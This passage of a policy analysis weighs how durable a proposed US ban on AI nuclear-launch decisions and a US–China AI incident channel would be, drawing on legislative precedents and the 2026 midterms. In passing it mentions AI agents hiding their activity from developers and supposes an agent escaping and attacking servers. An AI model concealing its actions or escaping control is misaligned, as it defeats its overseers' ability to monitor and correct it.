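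The pledge has no clear advantage on personnel either. The White House's list for Geneva doesn't include China's defence ministry or armed forces, whose officers would have to carry out any nuclear promise. According to Shanahan, the Lima statement was possible only because of "years of quiet dialogue" between unofficial experts. So the pledge also depended on a long exchange with Chinese specialists, much of it private, but it has attracted little of the suspicion that surrounds the AI talks.

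One explanation is that the pledge doesn't require Washington to stop anything it now does. It therefore meets Senator Banks's test of serving American security even if China cheats. The explanation also fits shifts in opinion. The Senate committee left out a nuclear rule that might have restricted targeting software, and some critics who reject a pause in AI development accept narrow talks with Beijing. But the explanation doesn't account for everyone. An incident channel would require Washington to give up very little, yet at least one senator distrusted the talks before anyone had proposed concessions.

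Perhaps he and others distrust the AI talks because they involve exchanging information, while the pledge reveals nothing. But the pledge reveals nothing only because nobody has asked for proof. If China demanded to inspect American launch software, the fear of leaks would be far greater than anything the AI talks have caused. Kimmel's survey also suggests that fear of leaks explains only part of the distrust. He asked people who had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden to rate twelve possible topics for AI safety talks. Only nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software scored above 50% for feasibility. Kimmel says the software work would require close cooperation, and it would presumably mean sharing details of those flaws. He doesn't give the size of the group, and feasibility isn't the same as political acceptance in Washington,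 so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Familiarity probably helps the nuclear rules as well. Members of Congress can understand without a briefing why a computer shouldn't start a nuclear war. The risk of an AI agent hiding its activity from its developer takes longer to explain, although this summer's incidents gave legislators examples.

But legislators have also understood terrorism and biological weapons for decades, and the former negotiators in Kimmel's survey didn't rate talks on either as more than 50% feasible. If familiarity were the main reason for the nuclear pledge's easy reception, those topics should have done better. A better explanation is how little Washington had to give up, which suggests that supporters of AI talks will meet the least resistance if they begin with steps that pass Banks's test.

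## What makes a policy survive a change of administration?

Researchers have measured how long American laws and international agreements last, and two existing clauses show how Congress keeps a rule in force from year to year. None of this evidence concerns AI, but it gives some basis for predicting what would happen to a ban on AI launch decisions, and to the incident channel with China, when a new president takes office in January 2029.

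### How long laws and agreements last

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied what happened to all 2,059 federal programmes that Congress established between 1971 and 2003. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that later Congresses often cut, altered or abolished programmes, and did so more often when control of Congress switched parties. Howell was arguing against the common academic assumption that an enacted bill is practically immortal.

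Programme terminations rose sharply in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency. Republicans also took over the Senate that January, so the rise could be due to the new president, the new majority or both.

Only part of this applies to a launch ban. A programme spends money, which gives a hostile Congress a reason to end it and an easy way to do so. A ban costs almost nothing, so people trying to cut the deficit would have little reason to target it. Party control probably matters for a ban too, because a new majority has less reason to protect its opponents' work.

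Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares treaties, which need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, with executive agreements, which are also made with other countries but need less approval. Some executive agreements need a simple majority in both chambers, many rely on a general authorisation that Congress gave in advance, and some rest on the president's own powers.

Nyarko studied 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012 using survival analysis, a method from medical research that compares how long patients live. He counted an agreement as over when it dropped out of *Treaties in Force*, the government's published list. Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after he allowed for subject, partner country, president and whether Democrats and Republicans shared control of the government. He attributes the difference to the political difficulty of winning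 the Senate's consent, because a president who takes that on shows the other country that he is serious.

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) objects that Nyarko left out how long the parties wanted each agreement to last. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States and Taiwan made four farm-export agreements in a row, changing the goods and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count the end of such an agreement as a failure even though the cooperation continued. Koremenos compares the end of such an agreement to a patient no longer going to hospital because a broken limb has healed.

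In her random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 included the United States. Among those, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with an unpredictable subject and to have an end date.

That sample is small, but the objection is a good one. Treaties do seem to last longer. It is much less clear that a given promise would last longer if it were put in a treaty, because presidents may save treaties for subjects that change slowly. AI is one of the least predictable subjects diplomats have dealt with.

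The incident channel is less formal than anything Nyarko counted. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two presidents agreed to set up the channel, but the public record is a summary from each government. Governments increasingly work this way. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, argue that nonbinding deals are overshadowing both treaties and executive agreements. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reports.

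### The missile floor

In every NDAA since fiscal 2017, Congress has required the Air Force to deploy at least 400 land-based nuclear missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* calls the number arbitrary and attributes it to members who feared any reduction in the force. For nine years, the minimum was an ordinary clause that both chambers had to renew each year. Section 1632 of the fiscal 2026 act put it in title 10 of the US Code, where it stays until Congress votes to change it. The same act requires the Air Force to keep at least 450 launch facilities, 50 more than 400 missiles need.

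The floor became law under Barack Obama, Trump and Biden. Adam Smith, a Democrat who has long questioned the need for so many land-based missiles, chaired the House Armed Services Committee from 2019 to 2023, and Congress still included the floor in the NDAA in each of those years.

The floor had determined supporters. The missile bases bring jobs to Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, and for much of this period those states had a Democratic senator as well as Republican ones. The federation links the move to permanent law with growing scrutiny of Sentinel, the replacement missile, which is late and over budget. Members may have wanted a permanent rule because they thought they could lose a yearly vote.

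This history is partly encouraging for supporters of a launch ban. A nuclear clause can start as a yearly rule and become permanent later, so a one-year ban in the final fiscal 2027 act would still be a decent result. But no town depends on the ban, so if negotiators left it out one year, hardly any voters would notice, and the sponsors would have to start again. Supporters therefore have a good reason to ask for permanent wording now.

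The legal minimum for missiles is a poor model for talks with Beijing, because Congress can order the Air Force to keep missiles in the ground but can't order China to answer a message. At most, it could require an American department to keep trained people on the U.S. side of a communication channel.

### The Wolf Amendment

Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA. In April 2011 he got a clause into a spending act to bar NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using federal money to work bilaterally with China unless Congress specifically authorised it. The clause also barred NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors. Wolf was concerned about espionage and human rights.

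Congress has repeated the restriction on NASA in its yearly spending laws ever since, under three presidents and majorities of both parties. Wolf left the House in January 2015. The clause probably outlasted his career because drafters start from the previous year's text, so it stays in unless someone removes it. A member who wanted to remove it would have to argue for working with China, which would win few votes at home.

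The White House challenged the clause almost immediately, when its science office took part in official dialogues with Chinese counterparts in May 2011. The Justice Department advised that Congress could not use its control of spending to stop the president's chosen representatives from conducting diplomacy. That October the Government Accountability Office concluded that the science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings, and the two opinions still conflict.

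Later versions of the clause let NASA work with China if it certifies that the activity carries no risk of transferring technology or data with security or economic implications, and that it won't knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found responsible for human rights abuses. NASA must normally tell Congress 30 days in advance. In 2021, NASA and China's space agency exchanged orbital data so that their spacecraft around Mars would not collide.

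A Congress that wanted to stop the AI talks could copy the Wolf clause. It would have to name the departments involved, including the Treasury, which now leads for the United States and which the Wolf clause never covered. The Mars exchange is mildly reassuring because it shows that a narrow exchange of safety data can go ahead under a broad ban. But requiring 30 days' notice would make an incident channel useless. A warning that an AI agent has escaped and is attacking Chinese servers has to go out within hours, so the new clause would need an emergency exception.

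The Wolf Amendment shows that a yearly funding prohibition like the nuclear ban can last fifteen years without becoming permanent, even without a local interest such as a missile base to sustain it. It also shows how a president might get around one. The Justice Department would not accept a limit on who talks to Chinese scientists, and it could raise at least as strong an objection to a limit on how the commander in chief orders a nuclear strike.

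The amendment also implies that talks with China need continued work to survive, unlike a restriction on contact, which lasts even when officials neglect it.

### A five-part test

The studies and the two cases suggest five things to ask about any policy:

- **Legal form:** what would somebody have to do to end it?
- **Cost of reversal:** who would lose, and would they make trouble?
- **Cross-party ownership:** have people in both parties worked for it, or at least voted for it by name?
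- **Continuing effort:** does it carry on if everybody forgets about it?
- **The other government:** could Beijing end it?

The table applies them to the Senate committee's launch ban and to the incident channel. Congress may still drop the ban, so the middle column shows what would be left without it, mainly the administration's promise to keep a human in the loop.

| Question | Launch ban, if it becomes permanent law | Promise alone, if Congress drops the ban | Incident channel |
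| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | Congress must pass a repeal | An official omits a sentence | Officials stop answering |
| Cost of reversal | Bad publicity; few people lose anything | Less publicity | Low now; higher if both sides come to rely on it |
| Cross-party ownership | Democrats wrote it; Republicans let it through | Officials under Biden and Trump have repeated it | Trump's officials proposed it; House Democrats asked for something similar |
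| Continuing effort | None to stay law; some to enforce | Someone must keep repeating it | Constant |
| The other government | Cannot end it | Cannot end it | Can end it at any time |

The ban does well on legal form and independence from Beijing, and is average on cost and ownership. The channel arguably has more bipartisan support than the ban, since a Republican White House negotiated it and leading Democrats want one, but Congress has not had to vote on it.

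The questions matter in different situations, so counting good and bad answers would be misleading. Legal form matters most when a president wants to end a policy, while the effort the policy needs matters more when he has no interest in it.

### Three presidents in January 2029

The Constitution does not let Trump run again, so a new president will take office on 20 January 2029. Suppose that by then the launch ban has been permanent law since December 2026 and the incident channel is working, with a small staff at each end.

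A president who dislikes both the nuclear human-control rules and the AI talks with China can close the channel to Beijing on his first day by telling staff not to answer. No law requires him to notify Congress, and nobody could sue. The danger is greatest if he tells nobody, because Beijing might then send an urgent question about an attack by an American AI agent, receive no reply and conclude that the attack was deliberate.

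The launch ban would be harder for a new president to undo. A separate repeal bill would probably need 60 Senate votes to end debate. He could try to put the repeal in the fiscal 2030 NDAA, but Congress usually finishes that act in December, eleven months into his term, and negotiators from the other party could refuse. It would be quicker to have Pentagon lawyers interpret the word "decision" narrowly, possibly in a classified memo. Congress could make this harder by requiring the Pentagon to send the armed services committees any legal interpretation of the ban. It already requires notice within 30 days when the Pentagon waives its autonomous weapons directive.

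An indifferent president is probably the most common kind for a subject this specialised, and the difference between the two policies is clearest under one. The ban stays in force, and the people who write requirements for new nuclear software follow the statute and leave out the forbidden function without consulting the White House. Enforcement could weaken, particularly if the Pentagon's testing office stays small, but someone would still have to break the law knowingly.

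The channel could lapse without anyone deciding to end it. The treasury secretary and his political staff leave at noon on inauguration day. If they run the channel, its contact list will be out of date by that evening, and the new secretary will spend his first months on the budget and the debt. Career officials stay on and can keep sending the regular test messages, so a channel they run could survive an indifferent president. The State Department's nuclear risk reduction centre, which has exchanged notices with Moscow since 1988, has outlasted six presidents this way, without a law of its own.

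A supportive president could easily improve the ban by ordering the Pentagon to define a launch decision so that a person must act after the warning arrives. That would close the gap for standing orders. He would also keep the channel staffed, but it wouldn't work without Beijing's cooperation. Biden could not prevent Beijing from suspending a crisis hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore it, but actual contacts remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

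The same report describes the first meeting of a US–China military working group on crisis communication, in Washington on 2–3 November 2026. The two governments are trying to finish a memorandum on the subject. If they do, some of its procedures might be used for the AI channel, but a dispute over Taiwan could then halt both the military and AI channels.

If Congress drops the launch ban, a hostile president could leave the human-in-the-loop sentence out of his next policy document, and section 1638 would still state the principle but carry no penalty. Under an indifferent president, the promise would depend on whether a drafter copied the old text. Trump's officials did copy it, despite disliking much else that Biden left them, so the promise could survive this way. A supportive president could renew it in a week, without help from Beijing or Congress.

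### The midterms as an early test

A durable policy must also survive changes in control of Congress. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, and the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. By 1 December, Democrats had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues.

Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) names the Democrats in line to lead the defence committees. The table adds three other committees that matter for AI or diplomacy, assuming their senior Democrats would become chairs, as is customary.

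| Committee | Likely chair | Record on the launch ban | Record on talks with China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate Armed Services | Jack Reed | Co-wrote the bill it came from | No specific promise known |
| House Armed Services | Adam Smith | No specific promise known | No specific promise known |
| Senate Foreign Relations | Chris Coons, the leading contender | Co-wrote the same bill | Led a resolution on the Chinese threat |
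| House Foreign Affairs | Gregory Meeks | No specific promise known | Led the House letter for sustained dialogue |
| Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell | No specific promise known | Joined the Senate letter for a formal agreement |

The incoming chairs have mostly promised investigations. According to Greenberg Traurig's summary, Smith said the day after the election that his first priority was oversight of the Pentagon, including more public testimony from senior officials and a revived investigations subcommittee. He also wanted a security policy that doesn't need a budget above $1 trillion, and more work with Republicans on Pentagon purchasing. Reed, Coons and Cantwell joined a statement demanding to know why Trump had intervened to get Nvidia's chief executive reinstated. None of these statements commits anyone to a launch ban or an incident channel.

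Democrats may not settle soon who handles AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept his post as Democratic leader by defeating Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI and organised the September letter that raised a mutual pause. Senators choose a leader for many reasons, so Van Hollen's defeat should not be read as a vote against talks with China.

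The election still helps the launch ban. If the fiscal 2027 bill fails, the work starts over under Democratic committee leaders, as Greenberg Traurig notes. Reed would chair the committee that writes the Senate's next version. Failure in December would probably delay the ban by a year rather than end it. Berry and his colleagues' finding supports this, because control would shift to the party that wrote the clause.

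The outlook in the House is less certain. Its strategic forces subcommittee, which handles nuclear command and control, will have new leaders from both parties. The current chairman, Scott DesJarlais, lost his seat, and the senior Democrat, Seth Moulton, ran unsuccessfully for the Senate. Defense Daily reports that Mike Rogers won't seek a waiver to stay on as the full committee's top Republican. Supporters of the ban would have to explain it to the new leaders, though those leaders would have no old position to defend.

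Democrats also can't write the ban into law alone. They would need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, assuming every member voted. So a ban enacted before 2029 would have passed with Republican votes, Trump's acceptance, or both. That would give it somewhat firmer support than it has now, although members could again vote for the whole bill without caring about the ban.

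The midterms are a weak test of the incident channel because Congress neither created nor runs it. Democrats can ask at hearings who answers the line, and they can fund staff. They could also require American companies to report accidents to the government, which would provide information to share through the channel. Representative Lori Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would expand such reporting, according to Lau and colleagues.

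Congress could also damage the channel by accident, as Pelosi's trip damaged the hotline. Stricter chip laws and hearings about Nvidia might persuade Beijing that talking brings no benefit. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the Global Times that the election had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. But he was speaking to a party newspaper on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, when reassurance was to be expected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' view that changing politics in Washington, along with chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal, could test the détente. Both views may be right, because until 2029 Trump decides whether Washington keeps talking, while Congress can affect how willing Beijing is to talk.

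### Should the longer-lasting policy come first?

A rule can last because it requires so little that nobody bothers to remove it. Koremenos makes this point about the international convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date. She argues that many such treaties are vague and required little change from the United States, while a series of coffee agreements, each with an expiry date, committed the country to more.

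Expiry dates made the coffee agreements possible. In 1962 exporting countries agreed to quotas that would raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room for it. Both sides could accept a temporary division because they would bargain again. They did so in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the first agreement to 30.8% in the last. The United States accepted higher prices to protect Latin American economies during the Cold War, and probably would not have joined an agreement with no end date.

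The missile floor also required little at first. When Congress first imposed it, the Obama administration already planned to keep 400 land-based missiles deployed under New START, so the floor mattered only if a later president wanted fewer. A launch ban would be similar. It could have no effect for twenty years and then stop one terrible purchase, which would easily justify the effort of passing it, but it would achieve nothing if the Pentagon never wanted such a system.

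Some invented numbers show how this affects the choice. Suppose the ban lasts twenty years, and that without it there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the Pentagon fields a system that launches nuclear weapons on its own. The ban then has about a 2% chance of being needed. Suppose the channel lasts only two years, but there is a 1 in 50 chance each year that one government mistakes an AI accident for an attack by the other. The channel then has about a 4% chance of being needed, twice the ban's, even though it lasts a tenth as long.

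That doesn't make the channel twice as valuable. The ban is worth far more if most misunderstandings would end in sanctions while an automated launch system could start a nuclear war, but the channel might be worth far more if a misunderstanding could itself lead to war. The calculation also assumes that both work when needed. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, and the answer depends on them at least as much as on how long either policy lasts.

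Durability is a poor way to rank the two agendas, but it helps identify what each still needs. The ban's supporters should worry less about whether it will last than about whether it covers enough, particularly standing orders and software that recommends targets. Stronger wording might lose some Republican support, but that could be a reasonable trade because the ban would change little as written.

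The most useful work on the channel is finding permanent staff and giving them something routine to send. A fixed term might also help. Diplomats can't know what an AI incident will look like in 2030, and an agreement that expires after three years would let both governments redefine the term without either having to withdraw. The US–China science and technology agreement, first signed in 1979, has worked this way. The two governments have usually renewed it every five years, and in December 2024 they extended it again with a narrower scope.

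A three-year AI agreement signed in early 2027 would come up for renewal in early 2030. The next president would have been in office for a year by then, long enough for the new officials to have used the line and formed an opinion of it.
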